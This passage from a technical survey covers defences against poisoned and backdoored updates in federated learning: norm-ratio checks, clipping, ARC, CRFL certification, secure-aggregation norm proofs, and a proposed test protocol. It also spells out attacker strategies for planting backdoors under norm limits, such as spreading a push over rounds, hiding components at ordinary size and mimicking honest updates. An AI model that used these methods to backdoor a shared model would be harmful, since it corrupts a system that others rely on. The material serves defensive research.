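| Loss rises sharply at full length but stays low after division by n; settings don't explain the norm | Scaled backdoor | Software error that multiplied an honest update |

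## Rejecting, clipping or rescaling a flagged update

When an update fails the test, the server usually has to act before anyone knows whether the cause is an attack, unusual data or a software error. It can reject the update, clip it, rescale all updates to the same norm, or stop accepting updates from that worker.

### Four treatments of the example round

Rejection removes the update from the round. Clipping shortens it to a limit M but keeps its direction. The server multiplies the update by the smaller of 1 and M divided by the norm:

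clip(u) = u · min(1, M / ‖u‖)

If the clipping threshold M is set to τN, clipping changes exactly the updates that the ratio test flags. Rescaling multiplies every update u by N/‖u‖, so they all end up with norm N. Exclusion rejects the current update and every later one from the same worker.

The table shows these treatments applied to the example round, with N set to the median of 1.0. The last column gives the attacker's share of the total norm that goes into the average.

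| Treatment | Smallest honest update | Unusual honest update | Attacker's update | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 2.6 | 40 | 80% |
| Reject, τ = 3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Reject, τ = 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Clip, τ = 3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 23% |
| Clip, τ = 2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 17% |
| Clip, τ = 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11% |
| Rescale | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Exclusion has the same effect as rejection in this round. Rejection with τ = 3 gives the best result here because the threshold happens to fall between the two large updates. With τ = 2, rejection discards the honest worker's update, while clipping shortens it to 77% of its original length.

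The formula divides by zero if an update is all zeros. Sun and colleagues use the equivalent form u / max(1, ‖u‖/M), which avoids this.

After a rejection, the server can divide the sum of the accepted updates by the original n, which makes the step shorter, or by the number of accepted updates. The second option gives each accepted update more weight, including those from undetected attackers. In the earlier round of 50 updates with ten attackers and τ = 3, wrongly rejecting five honest updates and dividing by 45 would raise the largest possible shift from 0.6N to 0.67N.

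### What each treatment costs

Rejecting an update discards what the model would have learned from it, which mostly affects workers with rare data. Cao and colleagues measured how discarding updates affects test error by training without any attack. On CIFAR-10, the error was 16% with plain averaging and 18% with their rescaling method. It was 24% with the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each weight, and 54% with Krum, which keeps a single update per round. They attribute the higher errors to the discarded updates.

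Krum is an extreme case because it discarded 99 of 100 updates. A norm test that rejects one or two should reduce accuracy far less. Krum also did worse than plain averaging on handwritten digits spread evenly across the workers, with an error of 10% against 4%. No worker had rare data in that test, so part of the lost accuracy probably comes from averaging fewer updates, which leaves more noise.

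Clipping and rescaling keep the direction of a rare worker's update but reduce its influence, which can change where training settles. Suppose nine workers have gradients of norm 1 that point one way, and a tenth has a gradient of norm 9 that points the opposite way. These cancel, so plain averaging would leave the model unchanged. Clipping the tenth gradient to norm 3 gives an average of norm 0.6 in the majority's direction, rescaling it to norm 1 gives 0.8, and rejecting it gives 1.0. All three treatments therefore move the model towards what suits the majority.

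Rescaling also enlarges small updates. If the model already fits a worker's data, the worker's update may have norm 0.05 and consist mostly of noise, and rescaling it to 1.0 multiplies that noise by 20. An attacker whose backdoor needs only a small change gets the same multiplication without having to boost the update. FLTrust counters this with its trust scores, but there is little evidence that enlarging small updates helps. In the comparison of variants on handwritten digits, shrinking only the large updates worked almost as well as full rescaling. Without any size control, the error stayed at or below 8% under the four attacks other than scaling, so most of the benefit came from shrinking large updates.

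Exclusion stops an attacker that would otherwise return every round. It also makes the threshold harder to find by trial and error, because the attacker loses an identity with each failed attempt. But false alarms exclude honest participants too, and these losses accumulate over the rounds. If the oilfield intrusion detector had excluded each site at its first rejection with κ = 2.5, and rejections were independent, half of the atypical sites would have been excluded within five rounds and half of the typical ones within 17. Exclusion is a weak defence where anyone may join, because an excluded attacker can come back under another name.

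The best treatment depends on why the update is too large. If a missing division made it 32 times too long, clipping shortens it and keeps its useful direction. If a hardware fault filled it with meaningless values, clipping can't make it useful. A server can therefore set two limits, clipping updates that exceed only the lower one and rejecting those that exceed the higher one. SignGuard also combines rejection with clipping.

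Even tight clipping does little against a backdoor that does not depend on scaling. In *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) clipped updates to a norm of 4, when honest norms were around 6, and added a little random noise to the average. A tenth of the workers were malicious and trained on pictures of sandals marked with a small plus sign and labeled "sneaker". When data was spread evenly across workers, the backdoor worked on 100% of the marked sandals with or without clipping. Ozdayi and colleagues still consider clipping useful against attackers who send arbitrarily large values to make the model diverge.

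### When the attacker knows the limit

Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows M and stays within it, in which case rejection and clipping both let the attacker's update through unchanged. With a limit of 3.0 in the example round, the attacker would send an update of norm 3.0 instead of 40, and the server would average the same ten vectors under either rule.

Rejection and clipping can still give different averages because honest workers do not adjust their updates to the limit. With a limit of 2.0, the attacker sends an update of norm 2.0. Rejection discards the honest update of norm 2.6, while clipping shortens it to 2.0. Clipping is the better choice against an informed attacker because it reduces the attacker's share of the total norm to 17%, compared with 21% under rejection.

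An attacker who does not know the norm limit M does better if the server clips flagged updates than if it rejects them. Under clipping, the attacker can send an update of any large size, and the server will shorten it to the largest norm allowed. Under rejection, the attacker has to guess M, and the server discards the update if the guess is too high. Sun and colleagues mention that a server could choose M at random, which would make overshooting risky only under rejection.

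Knowing the limit still helps an attacker when the server clips updates. If an update of norm 40 was meant to replace the model completely, the update clipped to norm 3.0 moves the model only 7.5% of the way to the backdoored version. An attacker who knows the limit can instead search for the most effective backdoor that an update of norm 3.0 or less can produce.

### Adaptive robust clipping

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, take the limit from the round itself. Their rule, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), requires only f, the largest number of malicious workers that the server should tolerate. In each round, the server does the following:

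1. It sorts the n updates by norm.
2. It computes k = ⌊2(f/n)(n − f)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
3. It clips the k largest updates to the norm of the next largest.
4. It combines all n updates with a robust aggregation rule, such as the trimmed mean, instead of a plain average.

With n = 10 and f = 1, the expression in brackets is 1.8, so k = 1. The server clips the attacker's update from norm 40 to 2.6 and leaves the unusual honest update unchanged. If the operator sets f = 2, k rises to 3, and the server clips the updates of norm 40, 2.6 and 1.2 to 1.1. With n = 50 and f = 10, k is 16, so the server clips at least six honest updates even when all ten attackers are present.

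If f is less than half of n, k is at least f, so the k + 1 largest updates include at least one honest one. The limit therefore cannot exceed the largest honest norm. As with dropping the f largest norms, this protection can fail if there are more attackers than the operator assumed.

ARC resembles Gupta and Vaidya's clipping variant, but the analysis by Allouah and colleagues also allows neural networks and heterogeneous data.

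#### The proof against fixed limits

Allouah and colleagues call an aggregation rule F robust if there is a constant c such that, for any set S of n − f updates,

‖F(u₁, …, uₙ) − ū_S‖² ≤ c · (average of ‖u_i − ū_S‖² over S)

where ū_S is the mean of the updates in S. The n − f honest updates form one such set. The rule's output must therefore stay close to the honest mean, and if all honest updates are identical, it must equal them exactly.

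Clipping updates to a fixed limit M before applying F breaks this property for every M and every c. Suppose all honest updates are the same vector, with norm 2M. The server halves each of them, so the output is half that vector. The left-hand side is then M², and the right-hand side is zero.

This counterexample is fairly harmless in practice, because a half-length step in the right direction only slows training. Clipping does more damage when honest updates differ, as in the example with nine workers against one, because it then changes the direction of the average.

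With ARC, the constant rises from c to at most c + 2f/(n − 2f). The proof requires at least one honest update to remain unclipped, which ARC guarantees by clipping fewer than n − f updates. Since no rule can have a constant below f/(n − 2f), ARC at most triples the constant. The theorem limits how much harm ARC can do but does not show that ARC helps.

The underlying lemma also covers a limit of τ times the median if τ is at least 1. At most half of the updates exceed this limit, and more than half of the workers are honest, so at least one honest update stays unclipped. The constant then rises by at most n/(n − 2f), which is 1.25 for n = 10 and f = 1, compared with 0.25 for ARC. The negative result therefore applies to limits that don't depend on the workers' updates, not to a ratio test based on the median.

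Another theorem shows that ARC improves the worst-case error if the honest gradients are small at the start of training and the share of attackers is close to the largest that any method can tolerate. How close it must be depends on a constant that is always above 640. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that when there are fewer workers than this constant, at most one value of f can qualify. The theorem therefore does little to explain their experiments, most of which used fewer than 20 workers.

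#### Experiments with one digit per worker

Allouah and colleagues created their most heterogeneous case by sorting MNIST's handwritten digits by label and splitting them equally among ten honest workers, so each worker had essentially one digit. They then added one or more attackers and ran five attacks. They recorded the highest test accuracy reached during training under each attack and reported the lowest of the five.

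With one attacker, accuracy was close to 15% without clipping and above 85% with ARC, whether the server used the trimmed mean or the geometric median. Accuracy with ARC stayed above 85% with two attackers, but with three it fell to about 70% for the trimmed mean. ARC helped much more when the data were spread unevenly. In a less uneven split with one attacker, it raised accuracy from below 65% to just under 98%, and with fairly even data it made little difference.

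The attack closest to scaling was Fall of Empires, in which the attacker sends a multiple of the honest average, usually with its sign reversed. The attacker chose the multiple at each step to do the most damage. When each worker had data for only one digit, this attack alone held accuracy at about 10% without clipping, compared with close to 90% with ARC.

Accuracy also depended on the initial weights. When Allouah and colleagues multiplied them by 5, accuracy fell to about 10% with or without ARC. It was similarly low without attackers, so ARC seems to preserve the benefit of good initial weights rather than compensate for bad ones.

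Experiments with 15 workers also compared ARC with fixed clipping limits of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20. With three attackers and one digit per worker, a limit of 2 gave a worst-case accuracy of 25%, against 75% for ARC. That limit did well against reversed gradients but failed when attackers trained on wrong labels. With a milder split of the digits, it was the best fixed limit against three attackers, but accuracy dropped below 50% with four. The limits tested were a factor of ten apart, so a finer search might have found a better one, but the operator would have to repeat that search whenever the data or the number of attackers changed.

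The results were similar on CIFAR-10 images with one attacker among 17 workers. The table gives the worst-case accuracy for two splits of the data.

| Split and aggregation rule | No clipping | ARC | Plain training, no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven, trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 76.5% |
| Uneven, geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 76.5% |
| Very uneven, trimmed mean | 40.7% | 60.5% | 70% |
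| Very uneven, geometric median | 16.0% | 60.0% | 70% |

Accuracy with ARC was still about 9 to 10 percentage points lower than without an attacker. The server used the correct f in all these experiments, so they do not measure the effect of a wrong guess.

### Certified predictions with CRFL

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) clips the shared model instead of the individual updates. In each round, the server averages the updates as usual, so an attacker's update of norm 40 enters the average at full length. The server then shrinks the resulting weights to a maximum norm ρ if necessary and adds Gaussian noise to every weight. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, which vote on each test input.

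If the vote is clear enough, the server can issue a certificate for that prediction. The certificate guarantees, with high probability, that the prediction would have been the same had the attackers trained on clean data. It holds as long as the pattern they added to their training examples has a norm below a certain radius. If f identical attackers strike together in one round, the radius is

radius = σ · √(−ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)) / (√(2D) · L · fαβsℓq)

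p_A is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the attack round. L limits how strongly the gradient responds to a change in the data. Each attacker has weight α in the average and boost factor β, and takes s local steps at learning rate ℓ with a share q of poisoned examples in each batch. D is the product of the factors 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, one for each round after the attack.

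Doubling either the boost factor β or the number of attackers halves the radius. Adding workers normally enlarges the radius by reducing α, but an attacker can cancel this effect by setting β = n. The operator does not know f, β or q and has to assume values for them, so the certificate holds only against attacks no stronger than assumed.

In theory, the radius grows without limit as more clean rounds follow the attack, because every factor in D is below 1. But extra rounds did not increase the largest radius in the experiments, and Xie and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems. Exact arithmetic would not necessarily help, because if ρ is ten times σ, each factor differs from 1 by about 10⁻²³, and a million rounds would barely change the radius.

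The guarantee covers only attackers who train on poisoned data and then multiply the resulting update, not those who send arbitrary vectors. It also requires a convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks. Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, on two sets of handwritten characters and a set of loan records. They used a value of L that holds only when an example's label stays the same, so the reported radii cover the pattern that a backdoor attack adds to an example but not the false label.

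Later work has compared CRFL with other methods and tested it under stronger attacks. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports larger radii and higher accuracy for its own method, WPCRA, than for CRFL. With four attackers among ten workers, WPCRA had an accuracy of 73.4% and a radius of 4.62, while CRFL had 70.2% and −0.28. These radii are probably logarithms, since a distance can't be negative, so their ratio means little.

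In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), CRFL could not certify any prediction against a pattern with a norm above 0.0035. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by a single grey level (1/255) gives a norm of 0.0039, which is already above that limit.

Implementations of CRFL should use the clipping formula from the original paper, because *FedGraM* (2025) inverts the fraction. With a limit of 3, the inverted formula would leave a vector of norm 40 unchanged and shrink one of norm 0.6 to 0.12.

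## How much harm fits under the threshold

Rejection and clipping limit an update's length, but an attacker can still do harm within that limit. The amount of harm depends on how much the honest updates cancel each other out, how many attackers take part, and for how long.

### The bound and the honest average

Averaging shrinks honest updates more than coordinated malicious ones. Honest updates that are pure noise mostly cancel, while ten attackers in a round of 50 can add up to 0.6N at τ = 3, by the earlier bound fτN/n.

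Real updates also contain a signal, a component that all honest workers share. Let s be the signal's share of the squared norm of an honest update. In a round of 50 with ten attackers, the 40 honest workers contribute a vector of norm

(N/50) · √(40²s + 40(1 − s))

| Signal share (s) | Honest contribution | Attackers' 0.6N divided by the honest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.13N | 4.7 |
| 10% | 0.28N | 2.1 |
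| 50% | 0.57N | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0.80N | 0.75 |

The honest workers outweigh the attackers only if the signal's share of the squared norm, s, is more than about 55%. With small batches, or late in training, s may be much lower. Even a threshold of τ = 1 would let the ten attackers add 0.2N, which is more than the honest contribution when s is zero. The ratio test compares an update's norm with the norms of other single updates, but the model moves by the average of the updates, which can have a far smaller norm.

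### Spreading a change over workers and rounds

Suppose a backdoor requires moving the model by 2N, with n = 50 and η = 1. The malicious updates must then add up to a vector of norm 100N. One attacker in one round would have a ratio of 100. Ten attackers in one round would each have a ratio of 10, which is above a threshold of 3. If the same ten spread the change evenly over four rounds, each ratio would fall to 2.5 and every update would pass. A single attacker who stays at the threshold would need 34 rounds.

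A steady push also accumulates faster than noise. With one attacker per round at a ratio of 3, the malicious push is 0.06N per round and the noise from the 49 honest workers is about 0.14N. After T rounds the push totals 0.06N · T, but the noise totals only about 0.14N · √T, because noise from different rounds partly cancels. The push exceeds the noise from the sixth round on, and after 100 rounds it is 6N, compared with about 1.4N for the noise.

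This calculation assumes that honest training does not undo the attacker's work. Suppose instead that honest updates erase a fraction δ of the accumulated change in every round, and that an attacker adds a change of norm a every k rounds. Just after each attack, the accumulated change then approaches

a / (1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ)

With a = 0.06N and an attack every ten rounds, the limit is 0.09N if honest training erases 10% of the build-up per round and 0.63N if it erases 1%. Honest training erases the backdoor slowly when few honest workers have data that contradict it. The ratio test checks each round separately, so it cannot detect the build-up.

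### Changes of direction at ordinary size

An attacker can add a malicious component to an update without noticeably increasing its norm. Suppose an honest update has norm 1.0 and the attacker adds a component of norm 0.5 at right angles to it. The total norm is √(1.0² + 0.5²), or 1.12. Shrinking the whole update by 11% brings the norm back to 1.0 and leaves a malicious component of norm 0.45. Neither version would stand out in the example round, where honest norms ranged from 0.6 to 2.6.

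*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, describes several attacks that produce updates resembling honest ones. In the mimic attack, malicious workers copy the update of one honest worker, which gives that worker's data too much influence. The copies have the same norm and direction as an honest update, so neither norm checks nor sign checks can expose them. A server could look for duplicates, but it could not tell from the vectors alone which worker sent the original.

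### The dispute over norm limits

The 2019 experiment by Sun and colleagues suggested that a well-chosen norm limit could stop a backdoor while barely hurting performance on the main task. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) disputed this with backdoors that affect only rare inputs. For example, one was meant to make an image classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and another to make a digit classifier read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. The ordinary training data contained neither kind of image.

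Wang and colleagues used five tasks, with 200 to 80,000 workers in total and 10 to 100 in each round. On three of them, they tested defences against one attacker who took part every ten rounds. The norm limit was 2 for CIFAR-10 images and handwritten digits, and 1.5 for classifying tweets as positive or negative. Attackers who controlled their updates and kept them within a carefully chosen norm got past every defence tested. Attackers who only poisoned their own training data also got past the norm limit. Wang and colleagues suggest that these attackers planted the backdoor gradually, through a series of clipped updates.

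The digit experiment used the same handwriting collection and the same 30 users per round as Sun and colleagues. Its norm limit was 2 instead of 3, and the attacker appeared a tenth as often. The two limits may not be equally strict, because honest norms depend on the local training settings. Still, the choice of backdoor probably explains much of the difference. In the earlier experiment, honest users could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits. When Wang and colleagues gave honest workers some of the rare examples with correct labels, the attack weakened on all five tasks, though it remained fairly strong when honest workers held half of those examples.

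They also prove a link between backdoors and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Suppose an alteration of norm at most ε is enough to fool the model on each of k inputs. Then, under the theorem's conditions, a change to one layer's weights of size at most

ε√k / ρ

plants a backdoor for those inputs without affecting the model's answers on the ordinary examples. Here ρ is the smallest singular value of a matrix that holds the layer's activations for all the examples. It is small when some of these activations are nearly redundant. The result suggests that a model that is easy to fool may need only a small malicious update. But the proof requires the activations to be linearly independent, so the layer must have at least as many units as there are examples. With 50,000 training images, most layers would not meet this condition.

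In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that the literature exaggerates the threat by assuming too many attackers. If an app has a billion installations, an attacker with 25% of the users would control 250 million phones. They consider up to 0.1% plausible for attackers who only alter training data, and up to 0.01% for those who break into devices and control the updates. At their estimated price of about $25 per device, even 0.01% of a billion would mean 100,000 phones and $2.5 million before operating costs. The argument assumes that the operator can keep out fake accounts, so it does not apply where anyone may join under many names.

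The experiments covered three datasets with 1,000 to 34,000 users, of whom 25 or 50 took part in each round. The attackers tried to lower the model's overall accuracy. Those who controlled their updates knew the norm limit and sent updates as large as it allowed. With up to 1% malicious users, the norm limit kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point on all three datasets. Defences that require more computation did no better. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious users, accuracy under the norm limit fell by less than five percentage points. It did not fall under two other defences, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates that lie close together. Small harmful changes can therefore accumulate under a norm limit even when only 0.1% of users are malicious.

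Shejwalkar and colleagues also conclude that plain averaging is robust at realistic attacker shares, but their measure of harm makes this doubtful. They compare the highest accuracy reached during training with and without an attack, which misses any collapse after the peak. In their handwriting experiment, 500 rounds of 50 users with 0.01% attackers would include about 2.5 malicious updates on average. Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplied its update by a factor such as 10²⁰, and one such update is enough to destroy the model. Yet the paper gives the accuracy loss as about two percentage points in one place and ten in another, probably because the model peaked before the first malicious update arrived. These results therefore do not justify leaving out a norm check.

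Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, also tested backdoors, with a norm limit as the only defence in their main experiments. They introduced Anticipate, an attack that plans around other users' updates and was later used to test FeRA. One attacker took part in 50 or 100 rounds chosen at random from the first 500. Training then continued without attacks until round 2,000. The table compares Anticipate with an older attack that ignores later updates and scales its own update to the norm limit. It shows the average backdoor accuracy after the last attack, over five runs.

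| Task | Malicious updates among the first 5,000 | Older attack | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 100 | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, even data | 100 | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Reddit word prediction | 50 | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Tweet sentiment | 100 | 26.9% | 29.9% |

Anticipate made a large difference on images and word prediction but hardly any on tweets. Wen and colleagues chose enough attacks for the older attack to have some success, so the table does not show how few would be enough. They describe the norm limit as tight but do not give its value, so it can't be converted to τ. The attack weakened as more users took part in each round, and with more than 20, 100 attack rounds were no longer enough to make it effective.

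They still call norm bounding "a necessary defense", because without it one attacker could replace the whole model, but they recommend adding other defences. Krum, Multi-Krum and the median of each weight all stopped Anticipate but noticeably reduced accuracy on the main task.

*Hammer and Anvil* tests norm limits in a much smaller group of 20 workers training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacker scales its update to exactly the limit. The table gives averages over three runs.

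| Defence | Attackers among 20 workers | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.62% | 83.02% |
| Norm limit | 1 | 90.49% | 87.93% |
| Norm limit | 8 | 99.97% | 86.30% |

A single attacker planted a reliable backdoor that did not show up in main-task accuracy. The paper assumes that the attacker sees every honest update before sending its own, which seems unrealistic. This result does not depend on that assumption, because the attack on the norm limit uses only the value of the limit. The broader claim that one attacker can defeat any usable limit has less support, because the paper does not report results for a range of limits.

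*Hammer and Anvil* also combines defences against large changes with a final stage of training on clean data, which is meant to remove small ones. With a norm limit and 2,000 clean examples, breaking the defence took four attackers instead of one, and the backdoor then worked on 68% of inputs. Three combinations without a fixed norm limit withstood eight attackers, with the backdoor working on 14% to 36% of inputs. The paper seems to count a defence as broken only above 50%, which is a generous standard because a backdoor that works a third of the time could still be useful to an attacker.

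### Why the results differ

The studies state their norm limits in different units, but the share of malicious updates allows a rough comparison. With M as this share, the bound fτN/n becomes an average of MτN per round, which over T rounds adds up to

M · T · τN

This total does not depend on the number of updates per round. The table uses τ = 3 and T = 100 for every study. For *Hammer and Anvil*, it assumes all 20 workers take part in every round.

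| Study | Malicious updates | Largest push in 100 rounds | Attacker's goal | Result with a norm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 3.3% | 10N | Backdoor that honest data can contradict | Stopped at a limit of 3, not at 5 |
| Wang and colleagues, digits | 0.33% | 1N | Backdoor on rare inputs | Attack succeeds |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 3N | Backdoor on rare inputs | Attack succeeds |
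| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 0.01% to 1% | 0.03N to 3N | Lower overall accuracy | Loss below one percentage point |
| Wen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 6N | Backdoor marked by a pattern | 74% to 81% backdoor accuracy |
| *Hammer and Anvil*, one attacker | 5% | 15N | Backdoor | 90% backdoor accuracy |

The number of attackers explains only part of the disagreement. At a malicious share of about 1%, a norm limit protected overall accuracy but did not stop a backdoor on rare inputs. Attackers must counteract most honest updates to lower overall accuracy, whereas honest updates do little to counteract a backdoor on rare inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that simple data poisoning can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, while the same method has no effect on overall accuracy even without a defence. Their results therefore support using norm limits to protect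 overall accuracy, but not to stop backdoors.

Sun and colleagues also tested a backdoor, with a larger share of malicious workers than in *Attack of the Tails*, and a norm limit stopped it. This is probably because honest workers had data that contradicted the backdoor, which corresponds to a larger δ in the erasure formula.

The share of malicious participants still matters for judging risk. At 0.01%, attackers could move the model by at most 0.15N in 500 rounds, less than a sixth of one typical honest update. That may be too little even for a rare backdoor, but none of these experiments tests a backdoor under a norm limit at that share. In a consortium of 20 organisations, however, a single malicious member makes up 5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems, but this doesn't show that a norm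 limit would stop an attack if one happened.

### A test protocol

Zhang and colleagues criticise the field for testing defences in isolation, against few attacks and with inconsistent settings. Their open-source benchmark, FLPoison, includes 15 attacks and 17 defences, which an operator can use as a starting point. A test of the norm-ratio check should include the following steps:

1. Train without attackers at several thresholds, such as τ = 1.5, 3 and 5, and once without a check. Record the main-task accuracy and, as in the calibration, the false alarm rate for each worker. In one test in *Attack of the Tails*, Krum never selected an update from any of the ten honest workers who held pictures of Southwest planes.
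2. Give the attacker the value of τ and let it use the full allowance. If N comes from the round's own updates, assume that the attacker can estimate it. Add an attack whose updates have ordinary norms, and a full-strength model replacement to confirm that the check works at all.
3. Test attempts to lower overall accuracy as well as backdoors. Use one backdoor that honest data contradict and another on inputs that no honest worker holds.
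4. Vary the number of attackers. In rounds of 50, f = 1, 5 and 10 would cover shares from 2% to 20%. If many more workers are enrolled than take part in each round, also draw the attackers at random from the whole pool, at the share the operator considers plausible.
5. Train for as many rounds as in deployment, since a backdoor that fails after 100 rounds may succeed after 1,000. Run some tests in which the attacks stop partway through, to see how long the backdoor lasts. Report the accuracy at the end of training as well as the peak.
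6. Repeat each setting with different random seeds. If an attack fails in all five runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 20 failures, the upper limit is 14%.
7. For every combination of τ and f, report attack success, main-task accuracy and the false alarm rate side by side. A low attack success rate means little if the model has learned nothing or the server has rejected half of the honest workers.

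The operator can then look for a threshold that keeps all three figures acceptable. If lowering τ harms accuracy or honest workers before it stops the backdoor, no threshold will make the norm check sufficient against that number of attackers. The operator should add a defence that uses other evidence, such as direction or loss, and repeat the tests with an attacker who knows about both defences.

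## Running the check when no server sees every update

All the checks so far need a server that can read each update. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates. Peers that train without a server may see only a piece of each other's updates. In pipeline parallelism, workers pass intermediate results down a chain. These limits narrow the choice of reference and threshold.

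### Why secure aggregation hides the ratios

An update can reveal parts of the data it was computed from, so some federated systems hide individual updates from the server. Each worker adds a random vector, called a mask, to its update before sending it, and the masks of all workers sum to zero. With three workers, the masks could be a, b and −(a + b). When the server adds the three masked vectors, the masks cancel and only the sum of the updates remains.

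The arithmetic is modulo a large number q, so values wrap around like the hours on a clock. A masked vector therefore looks random whatever the size of the update inside it, and the server can't compute any ratios. It can't recover the individual norms from the sum either, because a sum of norm 40 could come from one update of norm 40 and nine that cancel each other out, or from ten updates of norm 4 that point the same way.

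### Proving that a norm is below a limit

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, use such proofs to enforce a norm limit B on hidden updates:

1. The server announces B.
2. The worker sends a commitment to each entry of its update, a number that hides the entry but prevents the worker from changing it later. Its main part has the form gʷhʳ, where w is the entry, r is the mask, and g and h are public constants. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their entries, so the server can add values it can't see.
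3. The worker also commits to the square of each entry and proves that each square matches its entry.
4. The server combines the commitments to the squares, and the worker proves that their sum is below B².
5. The worker proves that every single entry is small.

Step 5 prevents an attack that exploits the wrap-around. With q = 101, an update with entries 10 and 1 has squares that add up to 101, which wraps around to 0. Without step 5, the update would pass any limit despite its norm of about 10.

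The server computes the sum of the updates from the commitments used in the proofs, so a worker can't prove the limit on a small update and then contribute a large one. If a proof fails, the server discards the update. Honest workers clip their updates to B before making the proof, so unusual data can't make it fail. A failed proof therefore points to an attack or a software fault.

The worker needs to know the limit B before it can prove anything about it, so B can't depend on norms that nobody has disclosed. Computing a median under encryption is possible but would take a lot of computation. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses simple comparisons rather than rules based on sorting or pairwise distances, because those rules make the proofs much larger.

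RoFL offers two ways to choose B. The server can compute an update on public data, or the workers can report their norms openly and the server sets B to 1.5 times the median. Lycklama and colleagues argue that these reports need no proof because the median tolerates false values from up to half of the workers, and that disclosing a norm reveals little private information. A multiplier of 1.5 is strict enough that about 21% of honest workers would have to shorten their updates, assuming the log-normal spread used earlier with σ = 0.5.

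In tests with one attacker in every round, this limit stopped backdoors on common images without slowing training. On handwritten digits, the limit ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 over the run, so no fixed value could have matched it. It did not stop a backdoor on European-style 7s. After 75 rounds, that backdoor worked on half of the targeted digits. This fits the earlier explanation that norm limits protect poorly against backdoors on rare inputs.

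### What the proofs cost

For an update with 262,000 entries, a worker with 16 virtual processors took 157 seconds to create the norm proof, and a worker with two took 514 seconds. Each worker uploaded 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update. The server took 19 to 20 seconds per worker to check the proofs, or about 16 minutes for 50 workers checked one after another. It can spread this work over several machines, or check the proofs while the workers train for the next round and go back one round if a proof fails.

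Lycklama and colleagues also measured complete rounds with 48 workers. To reduce the number of entries, they trained some models in a smaller random subspace, which preserves the norm.

| Model | Parameters | Seconds per round, no proofs | With norm proofs | With proofs and subspace | Accuracy in the three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 2 | 131 | 26 | 99%, 99%, 97% |
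| CIFAR-10, small | 62,000 | 2 | 280 | 53 | 61%, 60%, 58% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 273,000 | 21 | 2,250 (extrapolated) | 208 | 86%, 85%, 82% |

A faster option limits the largest entry instead of the Euclidean norm. After the workers commit to their updates, the server asks for proofs about a random sample of entries. If at least 0.5% of the entries in a malicious update are too large, a sample of about 3,700 misses all of them with a probability of at most one in 100 million. This option reduced the worker's time from 154 seconds to 9. But it is a weak substitute for a limit on the norm, because an update with 262,000 entries, all at the limit, has a norm 512 times that limit. Sampling does not work for the Euclidean norm because a single unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around.

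*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents RiseFL, a system that uses random vectors to check the Euclidean norm of an update. Zhu and colleagues define the "degree of maliciousness" of an update u as ‖u‖/B, which is the norm ratio with B as the reference. In RiseFL, the worker proves statements about the inner products of its update with a set of public random vectors. If the entries of a random vector are independent standard normals, its inner product with u has standard deviation ‖u‖, so 1,000 inner products give an estimate of the norm with a standard error of about 2%. An update slightly over the limit may pass, but one far above it almost never will. Zhu and colleagues report that workers finished up to 53 times faster than with RoFL.

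A malicious worker can also disrupt the protocol itself. RoFL abandons the round when it detects that the masks don't cancel. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) removes the offending workers and completes the sum with the rest, using three exchanges of messages per round. The workers and the server agree on the norm limits beforehand. On one thread of a laptop-class processor, the Euclidean norm proof took 0.14 seconds for about 1,000 entries and 2.06 seconds for about 16,000. With the other proofs included, a worker needed 1.1 to 15 seconds and sent 166 to 660 KB.

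Ma and colleagues exclude large language models from their scope. At the rate they measured, the Euclidean norm proof alone would take about 35 hours for an update with a billion entries. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) proves the limit directly on the encrypted update, without a separate range proof for each entry. Norm proofs are still best suited to small models or heavily compressed updates, however.

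### Norms from pieces of an update

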